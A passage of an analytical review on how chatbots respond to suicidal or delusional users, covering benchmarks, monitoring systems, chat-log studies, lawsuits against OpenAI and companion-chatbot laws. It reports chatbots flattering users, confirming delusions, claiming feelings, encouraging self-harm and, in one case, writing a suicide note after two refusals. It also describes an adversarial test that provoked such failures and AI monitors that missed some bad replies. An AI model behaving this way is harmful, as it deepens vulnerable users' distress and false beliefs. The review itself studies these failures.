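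These differences may not be due to the chatbots alone. The donors chose which conversations to share, whereas the GPT-4.1 users were in a study. The AI that sorted the replies also missed about two-thirds of the cases in which a chatbot pushed back, set a limit or referred the user elsewhere. Most importantly, the audit covers many kinds of vulnerability, so it is only indirect evidence about how companion chatbots respond to suicidal users.

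### Risk that builds over a conversation

Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, argue that tests of single replies miss much of the danger. A conversation can harm someone without containing an unsafe message, for instance when the person loses sleep over it or withdraws from friends. Friendly or intimate language often appears only after the first few messages and then builds up. Harmful conversations can run to hundreds of messages over several weeks, and a score for the last reply doesn't show when the trouble began.

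They want researchers to score every turn and to check short tests against much longer conversations. They also want to measure what happens to people, because two users can write similar messages in very different states of mind. Researchers could ask people how sure they are of a belief after a conversation, whether they want to keep talking and how they slept that night.

Researchers commonly test longer conversations in two ways. They can write the user's messages in advance, which makes models easy to compare, but the script can't react to what the chatbot says. They can also have another AI play the user, as Bentley and colleagues do in VERA-MH with characters that clinicians designed. A simulated user can react, but may not react as a suicidal person would.

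DistressBench used scripted conversations, usually of three messages. Models scored 68.5% on these conversations and 74.2% on single messages. The longer conversations may have been harder, so the gap does not prove that replies got worse as conversations went on. Scoring only the final reply also lowers the result. In 21% of the longer conversations among the 200 the researchers examined, the model had suggested human help earlier but didn't repeat the suggestion in its final reply.

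Rein and colleagues tried to measure decline directly by asking clinicians to rate each turn, but gave up because their ratings agreed little more than chance would predict. This is a serious problem for the turn-by-turn scoring that Morrin's team wants. Even if AI judges were perfectly consistent, it would be unclear whether they were measuring the right thing.

Longer tests do find problems. In a separate part of DistressBench, testers deliberately tried to make one of Google's smaller models misbehave in 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, and succeeded in 18. The model agreed with or flattered the user during a crisis in 15 conversations and encouraged emotional dependence in ten. Ordinary users don't try to provoke such failures, so 18 in 20 is not an estimate of how often they occur in ordinary use. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes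 a less adversarial test by the company Mpathic, which used 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns designed by clinicians. The six leading models mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but struggled when risk was subtle or emerged slowly.

### Developers' safeguards

Developers have also begun to test longer conversations. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations. According to Morrin and colleagues, OpenAI published a 40-turn test in October 2025 in which the August version of GPT-5 gave desirable replies less often as conversations about suicide and self-harm went on. The October version was more stable. In December 2025, Anthropic published results from conversations that apparently lasted 15 turns, but it gave only overall rates, so readers can't tell whether replies got worse towards the end.

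An outside review, *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, concludes that newer chatbots respond much better than older ones when young people state suicidal thoughts explicitly. It also describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which a chatbot gave harmful content 44% of the time to a fictional 13-year-old struggling with self-harm.

A chatbot's overall score can rise because it returns fewer empty replies, not because its replies are better. In DistressBench, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 69.4% and its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 71.6%. But an empty final reply scores zero, and Fable 5 returned one in 7.5% of cases, compared with 1.7% for Fable 5.1. On the conversations that both answered, Fable 5.1 scored slightly lower, at 72.6% compared with 74.9%.

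The empty replies were also badly targeted. Fable 5 left 34.2% of conversations with increasingly agitated users unanswered, but only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. A filter seems to have caused this, though Rein and colleagues couldn't tell whether it was Anthropic's or came from the service they used to access the model, so people using Claude's own app may never encounter it.

A test that treats every refusal as safe would count these refusals to answer as successes. Morrin and colleagues doubt that abrupt endings are harmless, because people who leave therapy early tend to do worse and a dropped call to a crisis line can interrupt help that is working. Nobody has shown that a chatbot's refusal does the same damage, but it could be hard to bear for a person who has told no one else about their suicidal thoughts.

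### Passing users to human clinicians

A service can alert its own staff to contact a user at risk, as well as suggesting a helpline. To do this, it must detect risk reliably. Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, tested a separate AI monitor on 100 conversations written by clinicians. The monitor flagged every conversation in which the user showed signs of self-harm, with no false alarms. But it caught only 74% of the conversations in which the chatbot had responded badly to such signs.

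*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) tested the whole process with Sona, a mental health chatbot. In the study's second phase, 650 adults with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety used Sona for 30 days. Participants answered questions about suicidal thoughts in a questionnaire, and an AI model analysed each conversation after it ended. Either the answers or the analysis could trigger an alert to a team of trained counsellors.

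In a separate test on expert-labelled conversations, the AI detected all 58 with active suicidal thoughts and raised false alarms on two of the 309 with no sign of a crisis (about 0.6%). The researchers left out ambiguous conversations, so the false alarm rate may be higher in practice.

Even such a low rate would be a problem for a general-purpose chatbot, because so few of its users are suicidal at any one time. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. If a million people each had one conversation and the same proportion showed these signs, that would be 1,500 people.

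- The monitor would correctly flag all 1,500 people at risk.
- It would also flag about 6,500 of the other 998,500.
- Only about 19% of the alerts would be genuine.

Because the false alarm rate is uncertain, the true share could be anywhere from about 6% to 43%. A false alarm does little harm if it only leads the chatbot to ask an extra question, but it is more serious if it leads to a phone call from a stranger or a visit from the police.

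Alerts were much more common among Sona's users. Over the 30 days, 172 of the 650 participants triggered at least one, mostly through the questionnaire. Staff first tried to contact people after an average of 11.5 minutes, but reached 73 of the 172 (42%). In the first phase, when staff relied on phone calls and email, they reached 31%. Adding text messages may have helped, although the participants also differed between the two phases.

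One participant triggered an alert at the start, but the team could not reach them. A month later the same person triggered another alert, replied by text and described a concrete plan for suicide. The team then arranged for someone to check on the person at home.

The seven people the researchers interviewed generally appreciated the contact, though many were surprised by it. One said that "people were concerned about me, and that made me feel good". Others might not answer the calls, especially if they had chosen a chatbot so that nobody would know. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the calls prevented any harm.

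Of the 99 people Sona's staff never reached in the second phase, 55 kept using the chatbot after their first alert and had 546 more conversations with it. Staff emailed crisis resources to people they could not reach, but these 55 had no contact with a counsellor, so the quality of the chatbot's replies still mattered.

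## Delusions and deaths after long conversations

Most tests of chatbots last only a few exchanges, but many of the worst reported harms followed weeks or months of conversation. Some users came to believe that they had made a great discovery or that the chatbot was conscious. Others died by suicide. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) propose that long conversations could contribute to such harm through a feedback loop between a user's beliefs and a chatbot's replies.

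### How the loop works

*Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. Dohnány and colleagues use it as an analogy and don't assume that a chatbot believes anything. The loop has four steps:

1. The user states a belief, for example that colleagues are plotting against them.
2. The chatbot, which training has inclined to agree, treats the belief as reasonable and adds to it, perhaps by suggesting a motive.
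3. The user takes this as confirmation from a well-informed outsider and becomes surer.
4. The user states the belief more firmly, and the chatbot bases its next reply on the whole conversation so far.

The length of a conversation matters because of the fourth step. A language model continues the text in front of it, so a reply that assumes the plot is real fits better after a hundred messages about the plot than at the start. The same process can strengthen beliefs about the chatbot itself, such as the belief that it loves the user.

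A calculation with invented numbers shows the mistake in the third step. Suppose a user thinks there is a 20% chance the plot is real, which is odds of 0.25. They assume the chatbot is twice as likely to agree if the plot is real as if it isn't, so they double the odds each time it agrees. After five agreements the odds are 0.25 × 2⁵ = 8, or a probability of 89%. But if the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the plot was real, its agreement is not evidence, and the user should still think the chance is 20%.

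| How the user treats the chatbot's agreement | Belief in the plot after five agreements |
|---|---|
| As no evidence | 20% |
| As weak evidence (doubles the odds) | 89% |
| As strong evidence (multiplies the odds by four) | Over 99% |
| As weak evidence, but a trusted friend disagrees (divides the odds by eight) | 50% |

The third row resembles what can happen when a person has impaired *reality-testing*, the ability to check beliefs against evidence. Dohnány and colleagues cite research showing that people with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs from very little evidence. The last row shows what an isolated person lacks. Someone with few friends may also spend more time with the chatbot, and so hear more agreement as well as less disagreement. Socially anxious people may prefer a chatbot because it can't reject them, which makes them even less likely to hear another view.

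The researchers tested the idea in 300 simulated conversations about a worrying event at work. One copy of GPT-4o mini played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another played a chatbot. Over ten turns, paranoia in each one's messages increased paranoia in the other's.

This simulation is weak evidence about people. The simulated user is also a language model continuing the text in front of it, so it may be more easily led than a person. The researchers gave the chatbot one of six personas, some of which reinforced paranoia. They chose the personas to represent how a chatbot might behave after a long conversation, so the simulation can't show how often an ordinary chatbot would get into that state.

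The role of human-likeness in the loop is also uncertain. Dohnány and colleagues suspect that people who feel close to a chatbot find it harder to doubt, but acknowledge that direct evidence is limited. In one study they cite, people's beliefs about general knowledge shifted more if they saw the chatbot as intelligent. Seeing it as conscious predicted these shifts less well.

### Influence without an aim

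Researchers in the persuasion experiments gave the chatbot a position to argue for, but in the feedback loop the position comes from the user, and the loop can occur without the chatbot having been set any goal. A rule against hidden instructions to persuade would therefore not prevent the loop.

The usual measure of persuasion could miss this kind of influence. Suppose 100 users suspect that a neighbour is spying on them and another 100 think the neighbour is harmless. After talking to an agreeable chatbot, each group moves ten points further in its own direction. The average shift is zero, although all 200 people have become more certain. To detect the change, researchers would have to measure how confident people are in their existing beliefs. The sycophancy experiments by Cheng and colleagues came close to this, but their longest conversations had only eight rounds.

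The loop could also help a user who has begun to think they might recover, by making them surer of it. But people in despair often start out believing they won't, and a chatbot that builds on whatever they say would strengthen that belief.

### "AI psychosis"

*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) reviews reports of people whose delusions began or worsened during sustained chatbot use. A delusion is a belief that doesn't change in the face of contrary evidence. "AI psychosis" is a provisional label, not a diagnosis, and it may be misleading because the reports describe far fewer hallucinations and thought disorders than delusions.

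The reviewers describe a typical path in which a user who finds a chatbot helpful for ordinary tasks starts to discuss more personal or philosophical subjects and comes to trust it. The chatbot then agrees with unusual ideas and sometimes invents facts that support them. Lack of sleep can make the user's judgement worse. One man with no previous psychiatric diagnosis used ChatGPT for his son's assignment and, over three weeks, became convinced that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula. He became paranoid and stopped sleeping and eating properly.

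Much of the evidence comes from the media, but some comes from clinics. Danish researchers searched psychiatric notes and identified 38 patients whose chatbot use had apparently harmed them, most often through delusions, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The search could only find cases that clinicians had written down, so it may have missed patients whom nobody asked about chatbots. The researchers also could not prove from the notes that chatbots had caused the harm.

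In a case from the United States, a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot, which encouraged her and told her she wasn't crazy. It is difficult to establish whether the chatbot caused her delusion, because she had also been short of sleep and was taking prescription stimulants, either of which could have contributed.

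Olisaeloka and colleagues accept that the illness may sometimes come before the heavy chatbot use. A person entering a manic episode may sleep little, have racing ideas and want to talk about them at 3 a.m., when only a chatbot is available. The heavy use would then be an early symptom, though the chatbot could still make the episode worse.

### Nineteen chat histories

Clinical notes rarely include the conversations themselves. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Stanford University, examined the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm. Many came through a support group, and some had appeared in news stories. The 391,562 messages were too many to read closely, so the researchers had an AI model label each one for 28 features, such as delusional thinking or romantic interest.

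| Feature | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Chatbot attributed great significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot summarised what the user had said | 36.3% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot claimed or implied that it had feelings or consciousness | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| User showed delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |

More than 70% of the chatbots' messages (more than 80% elsewhere in the paper) contained at least one of six behaviours that the researchers counted as sycophantic. One of the six was summarising what the user had said, which good counsellors also do, so the total is less damning than it sounds. The chatbots' frequent claims of great significance are more worrying. One chatbot told a user that their idea could become intellectual property worth billions.

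Some of the results fit the feedback loop. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply consciousness. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message. Romance may have kept people talking, but people already absorbed in a conversation may also have been more likely to become romantic.

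The researchers checked by hand every message that the AI had labelled as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 suicidal messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56.4% of them, but encouraged or assisted self-harm after 9.9%, or about seven. It encouraged the user after a third of the 82 violent messages according to one part of the paper, and after 17% according to another. One of the 19 users died by suicide.

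These are rates among people who came to harm, so they can't be applied to users in general. The researchers also left out chat histories with no sign of delusions, so all 19 contained delusions by design. The study has no comparison group of people who talked to a chatbot just as much and stayed well. If chatbots flattered those people as often, flattery alone could not explain why the 19 became deluded.

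The labels are somewhat unreliable too. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the AI's agreement with the majority of human raters was 0.57, close to the 0.61 among the raters themselves. When the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced as ChatGPT's default. They had too few conversations with GPT-5 to compare the two models, but found sycophancy and delusions in those too.

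### A week of ordinary conversations

To find out how common such exchanges are, researchers need a sample that doesn't depend on people reporting harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The two lead researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, when they wrote the paper. An AI model rated the conversations so that the team did not have to read private messages.

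The researchers looked for what they call *disempowerment*, in which a user comes to hold false beliefs, makes value judgements that are not really their own, or acts against their own values. Transcripts seldom show whether this has happened, so the researchers mainly measured whether a conversation had the potential to cause it. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary.

| Type | What a severe case looks like | Severe cases |
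|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Distorted value judgements | The user relies on Claude to decide what is right or wrong | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user leaves many personal decisions to Claude | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. About 1 in 2,100 conversations showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief, such as acting on it. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort the user's beliefs.

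About 1 in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. The more vulnerable the user seemed, the more often the conversation had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Among those conversations, signs of actual disempowerment were also more common when users seemed more vulnerable.

This is some of the most direct evidence that vulnerable users have riskier conversations, but the same AI model judged both the user's vulnerability and the risk from the same transcript. If a user says that the secret service is following them and Claude agrees, that one exchange could raise both ratings. The study also can't show whether Claude gave vulnerable users worse answers or whether they asked about subjects where any agreement is risky. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared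 with less than 1% of those about software.

The conversations that could distort beliefs looked much like the proposed loop. Users sought agreement, received it and built on it, and in most of these conversations the problem grew worse over time. Claude usually contributed by agreeing too readily, and seldom by making things up.

Anthropic emphasises that Claude did not push users in a particular direction and that users gave up their judgement voluntarily, which supports the distinction between the loop and ordinary persuasion. But "voluntarily" is a generous way to describe the choices of someone in an acute crisis, and a company has an obvious interest in stressing its users' responsibility. Anthropic does accept that Claude went along with these users when it should have redirected them.

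Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with potential for disempowerment. Their ratings fell below the usual level when they seemed to have acted on Claude's advice or judgements against their own values. The ratings stayed high when users had adopted a false belief and acted on it, presumably because they still thought the belief was true. A company that trains its chatbot on users' approval would therefore get no warning from users who still believed something false.

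The team rated each conversation separately, so the rates can't be converted into a share of users. The ratings might also miss a delusion that developed over 50 conversations, because each one could look only slightly odd on its own.

### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, the young woman in NPR's account, was a public health policy analyst who had left her job and was looking for another. In the autumn of 2024 she became anxious and slept badly, and by Thanksgiving she was using the word "depression". She moved in with her parents, who found her a therapist and doctors. She died by suicide in early February 2025, at age 29.

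Months later, her best friend found almost 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT on her laptop. Rottenberg had mostly used it for tasks such as finding recipes and applying for jobs. But she had also given it a popular set of instructions from Reddit to act as a therapist called Harry, and had told it about suicidal thoughts that she was hiding from everyone else.

ChatGPT advised Rottenberg to seek professional help, make a safety plan and contact a crisis line, though it is unclear whether she did. It twice refused to write a suicide note, but wrote one the third time she asked. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the conversations for NPR, said ChatGPT had responded to Rottenberg's requests but not necessarily to her state of mind. ChatGPT didn't explore why she was unwilling to tell her therapist.

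Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, believes that without the chatbot, the people around her daughter would have learned more about her distress, and she might still be alive. Reiley may be right, and the family was well placed to help. But Rottenberg was deeply ashamed of being ill and might have told nobody. The conversations can't settle this, because they show only what she did when she had a chatbot to talk to.

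Her death also doesn't fit the feedback loop very well, because NPR describes no delusion that grew from message to message. ChatGPT more likely harmed her by giving her a place to confide suicidal thoughts that she kept from people who could have acted. Reiley also thinks it should have challenged her daughter's harsh view of herself.

OpenAI told NPR that the case was heartbreaking and that it had continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses. In May 2026 it added an optional feature that can alert a contact the user has chosen. This might help someone willing to name a friend in advance, but a person determined to keep a secret can leave it off. Rottenberg's parents decided not to sue.

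### Raine v. OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025.

The parents allege that ChatGPT caused their son's suicide. According to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the case, they claim that the product was defectively designed and that OpenAI failed to warn users of the danger. Fortune (2025) reports that they also accuse OpenAI of putting continued use ahead of safety, so that its systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them. The parents point out that OpenAI blocks requests for copyrighted material and say that it chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm.

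On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI published a statement about safeguards it hoped to improve, including easier access to emergency services. Hoping to improve safeguards is not an admission that the existing ones caused a death. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) quotes the company as saying that its top priority was to make sure ChatGPT "doesn't make a hard moment worse".

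A judge ordered the case to be coordinated with similar ones so that one court could handle their shared evidence and legal questions. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, while National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts 12. Adam's father opposed coordination, according to the San Francisco Superior Court's order (2026), which put the cases on hold until a judge was assigned to them.

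By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, published the same day, treats it as an open question whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. One of the newer cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father says ChatGPT led his son to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer. If that is right, his case would fit the feedback loop more closely than Rottenberg's does.

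A separate federal case concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a judge allowed the case to continue alongside the California cases. The judge considered whether the two sets of cases overlapped too much and did not rule on whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

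### The states' lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for different ages and wants to work with the states.

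Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states coordinated their actions and used the same lawyers, and that long passages of the complaints are identical. The eight lawsuits are therefore not eight independent findings. The states may still have an easier task than the families in one respect, because they may be able to show that a company misled the public about safety without proving that its product caused a particular death.

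### What a single case can show

A complete chat history can show what a chatbot said, whether it missed a warning and whether a safeguard stopped working after repeated requests. It can sometimes also show where an idea came from. If a delusion first appears in the chatbot's messages and the user adopts it later, the user's earlier state of mind is less convincing as the only explanation. But no chat history can show what the user would have done without the chatbot.

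Many tragic cases together don't prove that chatbots raise the risk of suicide either. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and 10 in every 100,000 people like them die by suicide each year. Then 10,000 users would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect, and some of them would have talked to it about their despair. A chatbot that raised or lowered the risk by 5% would cause or prevent 500 deaths a year. Either way, journalists and lawyers could find dozens of histories as distressing as Rottenberg's.

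In the same example, an extra 500 deaths a year would be a disaster but almost impossible to notice among 10,000. The small number of publicised deaths is therefore no evidence that chatbots are safe.

A court has to decide whether a company is responsible for what happened to one person, and it can consider whether a safer design was available. Its verdict would not show researchers how often ChatGPT does harm, and OpenAI could win a case even if ChatGPT is unsafe for people in a crisis.

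### Surveys and the direction of cause

Surveys cover far more people than case reports, but they usually measure chatbot use and distress at the same time and tend to rely on people's own accounts. A teenager who says a chatbot made them feel worse may be right, or may be blaming it for distress that had another cause.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) found that most research on adolescents has this problem. It describes a survey of 1,003 young adults in which those at higher risk of psychosis had more than twice the odds of using AI intensively. The chatbots could have increased their risk, or people with paranoid or grandiose ideas may have more they want to discuss.

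One study that followed Chinese adolescents over time supports the second explanation, at least for more common problems. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. The study did not look at psychosis, though, and its averages could hide a few severe cases.

### The comparisons that are missing

Researchers could compare people who have just had a first psychotic episode with similar people who have not. Suppose that 60 of 300 patients had used a chatbot heavily, compared with 30 of 300 others. The odds of heavy use would be 60 ÷ 240 = 0.25 among the patients and 30 ÷ 270 = 0.11 among the others, a ratio of 2.25. By itself, this ratio would be no better evidence of cause than the survey of young adults, because early symptoms could have caused the heavy use. Researchers could use dated chat histories to check which came first.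 If the patients were already heavier users a year before anyone noticed a symptom, the chatbot would be a more plausible cause. If their use rose only after the first symptoms, it would look more like a consequence.

The Stanford researchers could also apply their 28 labels to equally long conversations by people who stayed well, and look for differences before the first delusional message. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised records of harm with independent researchers, including borderline cases that ended without serious harm. These would be especially useful because they might show what interrupts a spiral, such as a reply that disagrees, a night's sleep or a conversation with a friend.

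The strongest evidence would come from experiments run by chatbot companies. A company with a new version that disagrees more readily could release it to a random half of users first, then compare how often an odd idea develops into a fixed belief in each group's conversations. With millions of users, even a rare outcome would occur often enough to compare, and nobody would have to use a chatbot more harmful than the one already on sale. The company would still see only what people typed, so it would need hospital records or follow-up interviews to learn what happened to those who stopped writing.

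## Laws on human-like chatbots and users in distress

The lawsuits against OpenAI are about harm that has already happened, but legislators have also begun to set rules in advance. Laws in California and New York, national measures in China and two bans in the European Union's AI Act are in force. They differ most in whom they protect and what they require of companies.

| | In force since | Chatbots covered | Main duties towards adults | Enforcement |
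|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 243) | 1 January 2026 | Those able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | AI notice if users could be misled; suicide protocol | Lawsuits by people injured by a violation |
| New York (Article 47) | 5 November 2025 | Those designed to simulate a human-like relationship | AI notice daily and every three hours; suicide protocol | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
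| China (Interim Measures) | 15 July 2026 | Those that imitate a person and offer continuing emotional interaction | No fostering of dependence; two-hour reminders; intervention in a crisis | Regulators, by suspension or fines of up to 200,000 yuan |
| EU (AI Act, Article 5) | 2 February 2025 | All AI systems | No harmful manipulation or exploitation of certain vulnerabilities | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |

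### California

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude in *Adam's Law* that this definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. The California law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but many people use ChatGPT for both work and companionship.

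The company must tell adult users that the chatbot is not human, but only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. It must also have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, and the protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

The second duty doesn't require chatbots to avoid the subject of suicide, since a chatbot can discuss suicidal thoughts without encouraging them, but its wording leaves room for that harmful reading. Megan Garcia, whose son Sewell Setzer died by suicide after using a companion chatbot, welcomed the law in a press release from Senator Padilla's office. She said it would ensure that chatbots could not talk to vulnerable people about suicide at all. A company that read the law this way might have its chatbot change the subject just when a user had finally told someone about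 suicidal thoughts.

From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they made. The state will publish the figures, but they won't show how many suicidal users a chatbot missed or whether referred users contacted the crisis service.

Children will soon have much more protection than adults. Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine and signed on 10 September 2026, applies to users under 18. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), from July 2027 a child's chatbot must by default have its memory of past conversations turned off, and the child may use it for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from:

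- claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion
- expressing romantic interest or claiming a special understanding of the child
- flattering the child excessively
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- discouraging the child from telling a suitable adult about a health or safety concern.

This goes well beyond disclosure. It restricts both the human-like manner and the flattery that researchers have varied in experiments, so it does not depend on which does more harm.

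If a child seems about to attempt suicide, the company must either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes an obligation to alert parents, but the law's text lets the company choose between the two. After a death or serious self-harm linked to the conversations, the company must notify a parent if practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years.

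Adam's Law seems to leave a gap in protections for minors. SB 243 currently requires a break reminder every three hours and measures against sexual content for users the company knows are minors. Adam's Law removes those duties when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of their replacements start six months later.

### New York

New York's definition, as reproduced in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), is narrower. It covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The law exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance. A company that sells its chatbot as a work tool could therefore argue that the law doesn't apply, even if many people use it for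 comfort.

The duties are the same for adults and children. Users must see or hear a notice that they are not communicating with a human. The notice is required at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. The company must also make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts and self-harm, including by referring the user to a crisis service.

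Only New York's attorney general can enforce these duties under the article itself, and can act before anyone has been hurt. Penalties go to a suicide prevention fund. In California, a person injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but has to show the injury.

### China

China's rules are final and binding, although their title includes the word "interim". The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July (Duball, *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*).

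City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) is a Japanese law firm's full translation of interim measures on human-like interactive AI services. The rules cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction, such as care or companionship. Work assistants and question-answering services are exempt if they involve no such interaction.

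The rules prohibit a service from pleasing users so excessively that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer, and from using psychological manipulation to lead them into unreasonable decisions. A service also must not aim to replace social contact. If a user seems overly dependent, the service must conspicuously remind them that its replies come from AI. It must also remind all users to watch their time after every two hours of continuous use.

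Other provisions prohibit a chatbot from keeping a conversation going to stop a user from leaving, and require a company to give advance notice, if it can, before closing a service. Notice might ease the distress that some users of companion chatbots describe during outages.

The rules also require the company to collect details such as an emergency contact when users register. If a user shows extreme emotional swings, the chatbot must respond with calming content and encourage them to seek help. If there are clear signs of suicide or self-harm, the company must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The rules ban virtual partners and relatives for minors, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for other services.

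In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the rules for using a single criterion to identify vulnerable groups and propose adding a person's mental state. Minors and older people get special protection under the rules, but other adults get it only after showing signs of distress or dependence. Mental state would be hard to use as a category, though, because a company would have to ask users about it or infer it from their private conversations.

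The largest fine is 200,000 yuan (roughly $30,000) and applies only if a violation has harmed someone's life or health. A large company could easily afford it. Regulators can also suspend a service, which is a much more serious threat.

### The European Union

Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain uses of any AI system, and two of these bans are relevant to users in distress. A separate article covers telling people that they are talking to AI.

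Article 5(1)(a) bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort someone's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting vulnerabilities, but only those due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation", according to the wording Wiggin quotes.

A temporary emotional crisis probably isn't enough for the second ban to apply. It is not a matter of age, and EU law generally treats disability as a long-term impairment. A lasting depression might qualify, but six weeks of grief almost certainly would not. The best argument for applying the ban is that bereavement changes a person's social situation, for instance by leaving a widow alone. But the Act's introductory text gives extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority as examples of such situations, and both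 describe a person's position in society rather than their state of mind.

A grieving person may also be vulnerable on one of the listed grounds. For example, a widow might be left in debt, and a chatbot that used her debt to sell her a loan could fall under the ban. Using her grief to keep her talking would exploit a vulnerability other than her debt.

The first ban is more promising because it protects everyone. According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, significant harm includes psychological harm, and the guidelines take account of cumulative effects and how vulnerable the affected people are. Wiggin describes one of the guidelines' examples, a chatbot that exploits individual vulnerabilities to draw people into unhealthy habits or dangerous activities. So although grief is not a listed ground, it could help to show that the harm was significant.

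Manipulation is hard to prove. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that the guidelines permit "lawful persuasion", which is transparent, allows free and informed consent and complies with other laws. A chatbot that simply agrees with a despairing user has no obvious technique or aim, so the ban would be hard to apply to the feedback loop that Dohnány and colleagues describe.

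The potential fines are by far the largest of the four. Compliance Kit's *Prohibited AI Practice (Article 5 EU AI Act)* gives a maximum of €35 million or 7% of turnover, which would be €700 million for a company with €10 billion in turnover.

### One grieving adult under four laws

One hypothetical user is a 45-year-old woman whose husband died six weeks ago. She talks to a general-purpose chatbot every night from 11 p.m. to 1.30 a.m. It remembers their conversations and asks how she is coping. She knows it is a machine. She has stopped answering her sister's calls, but she has never mentioned suicide.

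In California, SB 243 probably covers the chatbot but doesn't require the company to do anything for her at this point. She has not been misled, so she needs no notice, and she has said nothing that would call for a crisis referral. From July 2027, Adam's Law could limit her to an hour at a time, because a company that doesn't check users' ages must give everyone the protections for children. The limit would not apply if the company confirmed that she is an adult.

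In New York, the company could argue that its product is a general assistant, not a simulated relationship. The unprompted questions about how she is coping would weaken that argument. If the law applies, she sees only one notice each night, at the start, because she stops half an hour before the next is due.

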